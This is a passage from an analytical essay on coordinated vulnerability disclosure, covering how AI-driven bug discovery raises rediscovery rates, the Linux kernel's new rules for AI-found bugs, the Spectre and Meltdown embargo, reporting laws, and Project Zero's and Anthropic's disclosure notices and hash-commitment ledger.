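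The two studies differ mainly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often other people found and disclosed vulnerabilities from one skilled group's private collection. Such a group may look for different vulnerabilities and use different methods than people who report bugs to vendors. Herr and his co-authors counted every case in which two parties reported the same bug, even if both had used the same testing tool. About 60% of the RAND vulnerabilities were in closed-source software, while the duplicate counts came entirely from open-source projects. The RAND sample was also much smaller, and its data are secret.

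The duplicate counts are the better guide for coordinated disclosure because they cover vulnerabilities that someone reported to a vendor. They suggest that before AI, serious vulnerabilities in popular software had roughly a 10% to 20% chance of being reported again within three months, so most 90-day embargoes were reasonably safe from rediscovery, though less safe than the RAND figure implies.

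### What changed in 2026

AI can raise the rate of rediscovery by helping each searcher find more vulnerabilities. If a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and an attacker finds 20 at random, the chance that a particular one is among them is 2%. If AI lets the attacker find 200, the chance rises to 20%. It is higher still if the original finder and the attacker use similar models, because their searches are likely to turn up the same bugs.

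Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Several other organisations told Anthropic that their rate of finding bugs had also risen more than tenfold. These figures make more frequent rediscovery likely, but they don't measure it. Mozilla's fixes also removed vulnerabilities that an attacker could otherwise have found.

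The direct evidence on rediscovery comes from software maintainers and is mostly impressions. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started a discussion on oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. Clemens Lang of Red Hat replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues while they were still under embargo. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, responded with a rough estimate that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were rediscovered.

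A third would be well above the 22% that Herr and his co-authors found for Android, the highest rate in their study. The developers who handle security reports for Linux describe something faster. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidance warns that AI-found bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". (The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system.)

None of these maintainers gave both the number of duplicates and the total number of reports over a fixed period, so a rate can't be calculated. Duplicates are also more memorable than reports that arrive once. Still, people on separate projects noticed the same change within a few weeks, which is good evidence that rediscovery has become more common, but not enough to tell whether the chance of rediscovery is 50% a year or 50% a month.

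Attackers also seem to need less time to turn a patch into an exploit. Before AI, the exploit developers in the RAND study took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability they had found into a working exploit, and they finished almost a third within a week. Silvanovich now considers zero days a reasonable, though imperfect, model of how long attackers need after a patch appears. Her figure is a practitioner's working assumption, and the RAND figure is for a different task, since a patch shows attackers which code was wrong.

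Once a fix is public, an exploit can follow quickly, as a Linux case from May 2026 shows. Hyunwoo Kim had found Dirty Frag, a pair of bugs that together let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux systems, and planned a coordinated disclosure for 12 May. A fix was already in the public source code. By 7 May, a programmer who goes by SiCk had published a related exploit called Copy Fail 2. Some people suspected a leak, but SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, said the exploit came from reading the public fix. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, quotes SiCk's timeline, according to which another security researcher had publicly likened the fix to Copy Fail, an earlier vulnerability of the same kind.

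In its headline, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, iTnews instead attributes the early disclosure to parallel discovery. Both causes may have contributed, since SiCk spoke for only one of the exploits in circulation. But skilled people could work backwards from a patch long before AI, as Christey and Wysopal recognised in 2002. The case is therefore better evidence that a public fix can end an embargo than that AI has made this happen sooner.

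### Whether to treat AI-found bugs as public

Stanley asked the mailing list whether to assume that anyone could find an AI-discovered vulnerability, and so stop handling such vulnerabilities under embargo. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that maintainers should. A model that finds a bug for a defender will probably give a similar result to an attacker who asks a similar question.

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer, already worked this way. He removes unneeded details from the description of a fix and releases the fix immediately. Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes "now play against security", because users stay exposed for as long as the developers do nothing. He didn't think the cost of the largest models would protect anyone, since an attacker could run a small model repeatedly until it found the same bug. In May, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, wrote that the maintainers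 of the Linux kernel and three DNS servers (programs that look up internet addresses) seemed to agree with Stanley's suggestion.

Some reasons for dropping embargoes have nothing to do with attackers. Stanley (2026) wrote that his projects had so many reports that handling them all privately was causing accidental leaks. Making reports public on arrival would let a much wider group help with the fixes. Many of his maintainers also used public AI services to write patches, which meant sending embargoed details to an outside company. Bachmeyer would count any such use of a cloud service as breaking the embargo, but not the use of a model on the maintainer's own computer.

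The debate reached the Linux kernel mailing list in May, when Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public, because a bug that somebody can find with standard tools is "by definition" not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, agreed strongly and cited the number of duplicate reports. He also argued that the information becomes public because AI companies feed their models' output back into training.

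The argument about training is the weaker of the two. Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, while his projects limit embargoes to 90 days. Some AI companies also promise in business contracts not to train models on the customer's prompts. Stanley wasn't sure that the companies would keep those promises, or that the delay would stay that long. The duplicate reports are a better reason for concern because they show that other people are already finding the same bugs.

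The kernel's developers adopted much of Torvalds's proposal in guidance that Tarreau wrote for Linux 7.1, as Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reported. Under the guidance, anyone who used AI to identify a bug must treat the bug as public. They describe it openly but leave out the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and send that privately if a maintainer asks.

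Once a fix is ready for a bug that is not public, a reporter or an affected party can ask the kernel's developers to hold it for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The developers allow this delay only for testing and a coordinated release. They publish fixes for public bugs immediately.

Withholding the reproducer preserves some secrecy, because an attacker who reads the report still has to write working code. This helps less as AI gets better at writing exploits. It may still help against unskilled attackers, since the danger in Schneier's graph jumped when a ready-made attack tool became available.

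Other contributors wanted to keep short embargoes. In the stopping rule, *q* is the chance that attackers already have the bug, and those who would drop even these embargoes think it is close to 1. Dahlman (2026) replied that *q* depends on how the finder discovered the bug. A small model on a home computer might find one bug, while finding another might require tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Stanley's colleagues similarly argued that somebody can find any vulnerability with enough time and money, so the possibility of finding one again is little evidence that attackers already have it.

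Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, was more concerned about *P*, the harm from publication. Few people know about a given bug until somebody publishes it, even though anyone could in theory find it. He pointed out that Dirty Frag had a website and public exploit code before it had a patch. He also suggested that any change could be temporary, since a program contains only a finite number of bugs. The number is finite for a fixed piece of code, but developers keep adding new code, and new bugs with it.

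Short embargoes look reasonable even at a fairly high rate of rediscovery. If a bug has a 50% chance of being rediscovered within a month, there is about an 85% chance that nobody else finds it within a week, so a fix that takes a week usually reaches users first. But if half of all AI-found bugs were rediscovered within a day, the earlier *P*/*S* value of 0.4 would limit the embargo to about 18 hours. The Linux developers' experience of same-day duplicates could justify their rule for the kernel, which many people search with the same tools. A bug in an obscure program, or one that took an expensive search to find, isn't necessarily as exposed.

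Under a more selective rule, maintainers would ask reporters which model they used and how much the search cost. They could then immediately publish findings that were cheap to produce and keep expensive ones under a short embargo. This would add work for maintainers, who already have too much, and reporters might exaggerate how difficult their search was. Silvanovich also favours keeping some delay for now, because she thinks it still helps in the short term, though less than it used to.

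### More reports than fixes

A short embargo works best if the fix arrives before it ends, but AI has increased the number of reports much faster than maintainers' capacity to handle them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them, and only 629, or about 12% of those reported, had a known patch.

One report in eight had a patch at the time of the count, but many of the others may have been too recent to have one, so the count doesn't show what share maintainers eventually fix. Some of the findings that Anthropic lists as reported are dated 31 October, two days before the count. A better measure would be the share of one month's reports that had a patch after 30, 60 and 90 days.

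The 5,087 reports also include some that don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that some may be false positives. Outside security firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but the unreviewed ones may be less reliable. Even a real vulnerability may stay unpatched if it affects code that attackers can't normally reach.

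The figures can also miss patches, because some maintainers fix a vulnerability without announcing it and Anthropic has to notice the change itself. They don't measure how many users have installed the patches.

The figures do show a large queue. About 4,460 reports had no known patch, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were false, trivial or only a few days old. Earlier, as of 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributed the low number partly to recent reports and unannounced patches, but also to an already overloaded security system. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

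In the same update, Anthropic said that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Still, it suggests that maintainers can often patch a bug quickly enough for a short embargo once they start on it. With a 50% monthly chance of rediscovery, 72% of bugs would go those two weeks without anyone else finding them. If a bug first waits three months for a maintainer's attention, the chance that nobody else finds it during the wait is only 12%.

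Companies used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were fixing their own code. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who must check each report, test a repair and agree on its release with the finder. These steps may be a bigger obstacle than writing the patches.

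Stanley hopes that dropping the embargo would bring in more help. Dahlman doubts this and expects public reports to interrupt maintainers more often and slow them down. Neither offered figures, and the answer probably depends on the project. The Linux kernel has many developers who can pick up a public report. On a project with one volunteer, attackers may well act on the report before any helpers do.

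Sending reports more slowly would ease the pressure on maintainers, but it would also delay fixes for vulnerabilities that attackers can already look for. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of those on to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 duplicate earlier reports, but Anthropic says many are real vulnerabilities it hasn't had the capacity to report.

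## Embargoes with many parties: Spectre and Meltdown

Most reports in Anthropic's queue concern a single project, so only a few people have to keep each one secret. Other vulnerabilities affect products from dozens of companies, which all need time to prepare before anybody publishes. The best-documented case is Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that together affected nearly every computer. A growing group of companies kept them secret from June 2017 until January 2018, when the embargo broke six days early.

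### Why no single company could fix them

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early, which is called speculative execution. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces of the discarded work stay in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can work out the contents of memory that should be off limits by timing how fast the processor fetches different pieces of data. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory, and Spectre made other programs leak their own data.

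*Today's CPU vulnerability* (Linton and Parseghian, 2018) explained that an attacker first had to run code on the target machine. Cloud companies, however, let anyone rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer on a shared server, and run code on it. Google's tests showed that an attack from one virtual machine could read the memory of another on the same server, which put passwords and encryption keys at risk.

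Chip makers could fix only part of the problem by issuing new microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers also had to change their operating systems, and cloud companies had to install the changes and restart their servers. Arm could not fix the affected chips itself because it licenses designs to other manufacturers, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*.

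A complete fix required new processor designs. Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, estimated that manufacturers might keep making vulnerable processors for up to 30 years, according to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*. The embargo could only allow time for partial protections, and someone had to decide when those were good enough.

### Seven months of secrecy

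Jann Horn of Project Zero reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. His first report left out Meltdown, which he had thought unlikely to work. Horn (2018) says he later tested Meltdown and reported it too, before another researcher published related work in late July.

Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August 2017. Project Zero eventually moved it to 9 January 2018 after consulting the companies, as Intel (2018) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. The new date was the day of Microsoft's monthly patch release.

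Horn relied on the chip makers to work out who else was affected, and asked them not to share the information unnecessarily. They initially failed to tell Google, even though it was an obvious party to include. Project Zero treats Google, its parent company, like any other vendor, so it expected Intel to tell Google, while the chip makers expected Project Zero to do so. SC Magazine reported this explanation from a 2018 conference panel where Google, Microsoft and Red Hat described their work on the flaws. Google's incident response team found out in July.

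At first the companies worked separately. When that proved too slow, they held a joint meeting in November, after their lawyers had agreed how to protect each company's confidential information. The Linux kernel's maintainers had joined only shortly before. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who works on kernel security, said on a panel that he tried to bring them in around late October and that the work sped up once they knew (Edge, 2018, *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities*).

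The table shows how much time some of the affected groups had before publication on 3 January.

| Group | When it learned of the flaws | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, AMD and Arm | 1 June | 216 days |
| Google's incident response team | July | 5 to 6 months |
| Linux kernel maintainers | Around late October | About 10 weeks |
| Developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system | Around Christmas | About 11 days |
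| CERT/CC, and US-CERT, the US government's emergency response team | 3 January | None |
| Divio, a small cloud provider | When the embargo broke | None |

Meanwhile, other researchers were finding the same flaws. Kocher was working on Spectre with academic colleagues, and they note in *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) that they learned of Project Zero's overlapping work only after reporting their own. In late November, Thomas Prescher of Cyberus Technology, a German security firm, got a Meltdown attack working. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria did the same on 3 December and told Intel the next day. Intel replied to both groups on 13 December that it already knew, according to the Taipei Times (2018).

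At least three other teams had found one or both flaws before the embargo ended. Anders Fogh, one of the researchers involved, argued in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) that years of published work on processor security had made the field ready for the discovery. On 28 July, Fogh had published a post about his own failed attempt at a Meltdown-style attack, which gave Prescher the idea.

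The companies' work on the fix also made outside researchers suspicious. Earlier in 2017 the Graz team had published KAISER, a change to Linux that separates the kernel's memory more strictly from that of other programs. They had designed it against a lesser weakness and did not know it would also stop Meltdown. In the autumn they noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft pushing hard to get KAISER into Linux, sometimes without saying why. Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400% longer, yet still wanted every Linux user to install it. The Graz researchers concluded that the companies must be hiding a much worse attack.

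The earlier formula for rediscovery assumes a fixed daily rate *r*, but here the rate probably rose during the embargo, because skilled outsiders could see work on a fix and infer where to look. The Graz team had a clue that was not available in June, so the December discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem that attackers would also have found the flaws by then.

### How the embargo broke

Linux developers discuss and publish proposed changes in the open, so they could not prepare KAISER, the Meltdown fix, in private without drawing attention. They had a plausible cover story because KAISER also protected a feature that hides the kernel's position in memory. There was none for Spectre, since even mentioning "speculative execution" would have revealed the flaw.

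The cover story grew less convincing as the date approached. On 18 December Linus Torvalds accepted a late change to the kernel one day after a new release, instead of holding it for the next one. Two days later the Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet wrote that the work looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline". Torvalds's calm acceptance was another clue, because the change slowed Linux down and he normally resists such changes.

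On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained on the public kernel mailing list why AMD's chips didn't need the patch. He wrote that they did not allow a certain kind of speculative access to memory, which told readers roughly what was wrong with the chips that did. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre secret* (2018), the news site The Register regarded this email as the trigger for its story. AMD was in the same embargo as its competitor Intel but had a commercial reason to object to the patch, which slowed processors and was about to be applied to AMD's chips as well as Intel's.

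The Register published *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* on 2 January. In it, Chris Williams reported that the Linux patches were public, with the explanatory comments removed from the code. He later argued that users needed to know how important the coming patches were, and that anyone able to exploit the flaw could have worked it out without his help.

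The next morning a researcher known as brainsmoke posted a picture of a working attack. He had not agreed to the embargo and had used the rumours as a guide. Google ended the embargo that afternoon because, as Linton and Parseghian explained, the growing speculation increased the risk of exploitation.

The main clues came from people doing their jobs in public, and none of these accounts describes an insider deliberately leaking the secret to the press. Stricter confidentiality agreements would not have hidden the Linux patches. Such agreements might have stopped the AMD email, but outsiders had already been suspicious for weeks.

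### The size of the circle

A party added to an embargo may be able to write a patch, test one on its own equipment, install it on millions of machines or prepare accurate advice. But it also adds people who could reveal something by accident, computers that an intruder could search, and sometimes work that outsiders can see.

The formula for rediscovery can include this risk. Suppose that *n* parties know of a vulnerability and that each leaks it at a rate *k*. The chance that the secret is out by time *T*, through a leak or through rediscovery, is

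1 − e^(−(*r* + *nk*)*T*)

If rediscovery is rare, doubling the number of parties requires halving the embargo to keep the risk the same. Manion of CERT/CC likewise told the US Senate in July 2018, in testimony on Spectre and Meltdown, that cases involving more parties need shorter embargoes. But these cases also tend to need more time, because the others have to wait for the slowest company.

One way to ease this conflict is to tell people in stages. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a leak rate of 0.5% a month and that nobody else rediscovers the flaw.

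| Who knows, and for how long | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 3 parties for 7 months | 10% |
| 50 parties for 7 months | 83% |
| 3 parties for 6 months, then 50 for 1 month | 29% |

Manion recommended this kind of staged disclosure. The companies that made the faulty component learn about the flaw first, followed by the companies that build the component into their products and have to change those products. In rare cases, major service providers and the people who protect critical infrastructure learn next, before the public. A vendor that refuses long embargoes can get notice shortly before publication.

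The formula treats every party as equally likely to leak, but an open-source project that has to write its patch in public reveals more than an organisation that only drafts a warning. In 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no early disclosures by the US government's response teams and only a few by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately. He was defending his own organisation's practice, and some leaks may have gone unnoticed. Still, his account suggests that telling CERT/CC a few weeks early would have added little risk.

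### Who learned late

FreeBSD's developers had good contacts with many of the companies involved, but they heard about the flaws only around Christmas. Benno Rice, a member of the project's core team, did not think anyone had acted maliciously. Developers of OpenBSD, a related operating system, complained in the 2018 slides *Speculation* that they had asked to join such embargoes and received no reply.

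Small cloud providers were in a similar position, even though they buy plenty of Intel's hardware. Divio learned of the flaws when everyone else did and had to switch its customers' sites to a read-only mode while it waited for fixes. Larger providers had enough engineers to build their own patched kernels. Corbet worried that notifying only the largest providers early would give them a competitive advantage. Josh Feinblum, security chief at the cloud provider DigitalOcean, complained that Intel's strict embargo had limited his company's understanding of the likely impact, GeekWire reported.

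CERT/CC's exclusion affected more people, because companies rely on its warnings. Its analysts learned of the flaws when the public websites went live, and wrote their notice in a hurry. They first recommended replacing the processor as the only solution. This was technically correct but useless to a manager with thousands of computers, and a few days later they changed the advice to installing patches. Will Dormann, one of the analysts, said that earlier notice would have allowed a more accurate document. Antivirus makers were also unprepared, and their programs blocked some of the patches.

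Even those inside the embargo could not always work together. In *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018), kernel developer Andy Lutomirski says that only a handful of Linux developers outside Intel learned of the flaws in good time, and that they had no way to reach the people preparing Linux for distribution to users.

Several patches were faulty. One for Windows 7 let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer. Intel's microcode made some machines unstable, and another Windows update stopped certain AMD computers from starting. Manion blamed the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, too little lead time. Exclusion from the embargo can't be the whole explanation, since Intel and Microsoft had known about the flaws for months. But Corbet noted that the Spectre patches, which developers had to write in private, were in poor shape when the embargo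 broke, and some did not fix what they were supposed to.

### The defence of a small circle

In January 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked seven companies to explain the embargo. None had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*.

Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help protect users. It had seen no sign of attacks and thought that most industrial control systems were at low risk because they don't run untrusted code. It believed that telling the operators of these systems would have made a leak more likely without producing protections any sooner. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before 9 January, but that the leak came first. Matt Linton of Google also defended the decision, saying that the US government could have done nothing with the knowledge.

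Cook pointed out that the embargo lasted six months and broke only six days early. If it had broken in July, users would have waited months for any fix. This is a strong argument for telling few people at the start, when nobody has a patch and a leak would do the most harm, but a weaker one for keeping CERT/CC out in late December, when the fixes were nearly ready and the secret was already getting out.

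Intel's defence also depends on a narrow idea of what counts as help. CERT/CC could not have written microcode, but it could have checked its own advice before millions of worried users needed it. Manion told the Senate that the process had been "reasonably successful" but that the companies had arguably gone too far to prevent early disclosure. He also thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large. If so, the companies should have prepared for it to end early and informed the people who would have to explain the flaws to the public.

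That preparation needs to allow time in case the embargo breaks early. Microsoft runs a programme that warns qualified governments five days before publication. The Spectre and Meltdown embargo broke six days early, so a warning on that schedule would have arrived a day too late.

Another objection is that the embargo may not have kept the flaws secret from the most capable attackers. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang argued on Cook's panel that state agencies probably learned of the flaws when the companies did, because they monitor the channels the companies used. He gave no evidence for this. If he was right, the embargo mainly kept the information from defenders and less capable attackers. Keeping it from less capable attackers is still useful, since there are many more of them.

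The companies also worried about fairness between governments. A government can be a customer, a regulator and an attacker, and telling one about a flaw early invites complaints from the rest. Members of Congress were annoyed partly because they believed the Chinese government had learned of the flaws before the US government did. Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, had been told under the embargo, but Linton said the claim that its engineers had told Beijing was only speculation. At the same event, someone from Lenovo said that only about a dozen employees had known, all of them in the United States.

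### What changed afterwards

The next large processor flaw, L1TF, became public in August 2018, and Intel handled it differently. It told Linux developers reasonably early and let all the parties talk to each other, according to the kernel developer Thomas Gleixner in *Handling of embargoed security issues* (2018), but some key people still joined late.

The developers then discussed a permanent arrangement. NDAs were a poor fit because some developers could not legally sign one, as Greg Kroah-Hartman pointed out (Greg KH, 2018). Lutomirski wanted "the opposite of an NDA" and, in a message that Gleixner quotes, proposed an informal agreement that would let developers discuss a flaw among themselves, set an end date and allow them to refuse an extension.

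By 2019 the Linux kernel had a written process for such embargoes, *Embargoed hardware issues*. A chip maker contacts a small team of hardware security officers, which has included Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. The officers bring in the developers they need, and everyone works through an encrypted mailing list. Developers pledge secrecy instead of signing a contract, and they lose access if they break the pledge. Some of the Linux Foundation's IT staff could technically read the lists too, but their employment contracts oblige them to keep the contents confidential.

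The process gives chip makers a known contact and lets the right developers work together. It helps small cloud providers less, and it can't bind anyone outside the group. OpenBSD's slides describe its developers as "free agents" because they had signed no NDA. They had tried to work out another processor flaw on their own, and people who had signed NDAs grumbled. Leaving skilled developers out of an embargo keeps the details from them, but it also means they haven't promised to stay silent about what they find themselves.

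FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, published guidelines on multi-party disclosure in June 2017, the month Horn sent his report. Manion thought that existing guidance already allowed companies to tell governments sooner, and that the problem was how companies applied it. FIRST revised its guidelines in 2020, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject in 2022. Such documents can help a company plan whom to call, but not judge whether a particular company or government is trustworthy.

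Project Zero still handles such cases as exceptions to its normal deadline, and may need to make them more often as the deadline gets shorter. The 30-day rule planned for 2028 would have ended the Spectre embargo on 1 July 2017, nearly four months before the Linux maintainers joined the work.

### Laws that require early notice

In 2017 the companies could decide for themselves whether to tell a government. Some laws now remove part of that choice.

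In 2024, the European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software sold there. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements from December 2027. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

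The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally informs its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this for security reasons, including when the vulnerability is under coordinated disclosure.

These duties would not have applied to Spectre and Meltdown during the embargo, because the companies knew of no attacks. The Act requires notice when secrecy is least useful, since at least one attacker already knows about the vulnerability. But it still means that more people learn of the vulnerability before a patch exists. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security specialists warned that the reports would give governments a store of unpatched vulnerabilities, which intruders could steal and agencies could misuse. The power to delay sharing reduces the risk of theft somewhat, but does little to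 prevent misuse.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide hardware or software there to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, even if nobody is exploiting them. The same regulations restrict publication before a fix exists and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's vendor.

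The ministry has also pressured companies that report elsewhere first. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An Alibaba engineer had told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and the ministry complained that Alibaba had not promptly told it too.

The Chinese rule makes it harder to decide whom to tell in an embargo like the one on Spectre. A computer maker subject to the rule would have to inform the ministry within two days, months before a patch was ready. If the other companies did not tell that company about the flaw to prevent this, its customers would get their fixes late.

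## What is published while the details are withheld

During the Spectre and Meltdown embargo, the Graz researchers had to guess from odd Linux patches that companies were hiding a flaw. Outsiders usually have to guess like this, and most don't even have patches as evidence. Until an embargo ends, they can't tell whether a finding exists, when the finder made it, or whether anyone will publish it. A finder could therefore exaggerate a finding, backdate it or drop it without being caught.

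Withheld details matter more when the finder is also promoting a product. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities to release to the public. Anthropic's main evidence was thousands of vulnerabilities, most of which it couldn't describe because over 99% had no patch. Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They wanted to know, for instance, how often the model had raised false alarms.

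Finders can release some information early without describing the vulnerability. Project Zero announces that a report exists, and Anthropic publishes a fingerprint of each finding so that people can later check the full text against it.

### Project Zero's early notices

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has announced each vulnerability within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) said each notice would name the vendor and the affected product, and give the report date and the deadline. For example, one entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* records a 9 October 2026 report to AMD about its Radeon graphics products, with a deadline of 7 January 2027.

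The notices are mainly for companies that build on other companies' products. A chip maker may finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their updates, a delay that Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees a notice can ask its supplier about the fix and prepare for it. The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week of reporting* gives the example of PC manufacturers, which coordinate their firmware updates with Windows updates.

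By default, Project Zero refuses to bring these companies into the embargo. It found that sharing reports under embargo increased the risk of leaks, slowed patches and led to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The Spectre embargo had similar problems. A notice gives everyone the same limited information, so nobody has to decide who should get it.

Vendors may worry that a notice will show attackers where to look. Willis replied that Project Zero would withhold technical details, exploit code and anything else it believed would materially help someone find the bug. He accepted that notices could bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn, but said these vendors now received only a minority of the team's reports. Project Zero had also argued that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so learning that a product has one helps an attacker little.

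This reply is convincing for a single notice but less so for a long list. On 3 November 2026 the page listed 44 open reports. Apple had received 33 of them, and 25 of those concerned its image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files. An attacker could reasonably conclude that this code contains more bugs, and AI has made it easier to look for them. But attackers probably already knew that code that opens pictures from strangers is worth searching, so it is hard to say how much the list helps them.

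Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but thought that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

The notices at least let outsiders check whether Google gets easier treatment. Of the six reports listed as past their deadline in November 2026, five concerned Google's Android and Pixel products, and two of those had been waiting for a fix since 17 March. Three of the first six notices were for BigWave, apparently an internal Google product. According to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025*, the BigWave fixes took 199 to 201 days.

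Readers still have to trust Project Zero about what it reported, because a notice contains nothing that would let them verify the report's text later. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site, compared the notices to an older practice among vulnerability researchers, who posted a product's name next to a hash of their report. Once the report was published, readers could use the hash to check that its text hadn't changed.

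### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a widely used one, "hello" produces a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" produces one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the text can quickly calculate its hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

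Suppose the researcher in the clinic case writes her report in March and publishes only its hash, which is called a hash commitment. When she publishes the report itself on 20 May, anybody can hash it and compare the result with the hash from March. If the two match, the report existed in March and has not changed since. This would help her if the vendor claimed that she had learned of the fault from its patch.

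A matching hash doesn't show that the report is true. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published 15 hashes with the announcement of the model and acknowledged that the files behind them "could be empty". A hash also doesn't show how serious a bug is, since the hash of a trivial bug looks just like the hash of a disastrous one.

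A published hash does not show that the finder has revealed everything. The finder could publish hashes of ten guesses in March and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Someone who had seen all ten hashes would notice that nine were still unexplained, so the hashes are more useful if the finder lists them all in one place and never removes any.

Short texts need extra protection because attackers can guess them. If the researcher commits only to the name of a program and the type of fault, an attacker could combine 10,000 likely programs with 50 types of fault. An ordinary computer can hash all 500,000 combinations within seconds and check them against the published hash. The researcher can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it, and keeping that string secret until she publishes the text. The attacker would then have to guess the string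 too, and a string with 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

### Anthropic's ledger

Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each of their 15 hashes with the document it was computed from within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability. Anthropic has since built a public ledger of the vulnerabilities that its models find in open-source software. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each entry starts almost blank and gains details in stages.

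| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug and an identifier |

In the last stage, the identifier links to a page about the finding, where readers can normally download the original text and check it against the hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, that text includes the bug's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the exploit code. The listed fields don't include a random value, which would make the text harder to guess. Most entries are probably safe without one, because guessing a whole technical description word for word is unrealistic, but entries with many empty fields would be easier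 to guess.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the commitment date from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that a finding is at least as old as the first public copy of the ledger that contains its hash.

The details Anthropic adds after sending a report don't include the report date or the disclosure deadline, both of which appear in Project Zero's notices. Outsiders can estimate both dates by watching for the change in status. They can still use the ledger to check on Anthropic, as Garrity did in June when he counted the findings past their deadline.

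Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries on the list, with their hashes and commitment dates, and labels them "withdrawn". It also strikes through a withdrawn entry if it had not yet revealed the finding. It may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong or already known, or because an edit to the details produced a new hash. Until a finding is revealed, outsiders can't see which reason applies. Anthropic could therefore withdraw an awkward finding without explaining why, but anyone who reads the list would see the withdrawal.

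The ledger also leaves out most of what the models produce. By November they had generated 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic lists only those it has reported or plans to report. This selection can make a model look more accurate than it is. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers confirmed a high or critical rating for 62% of them. The same calculation for findings on the ledger in November gives 96%.

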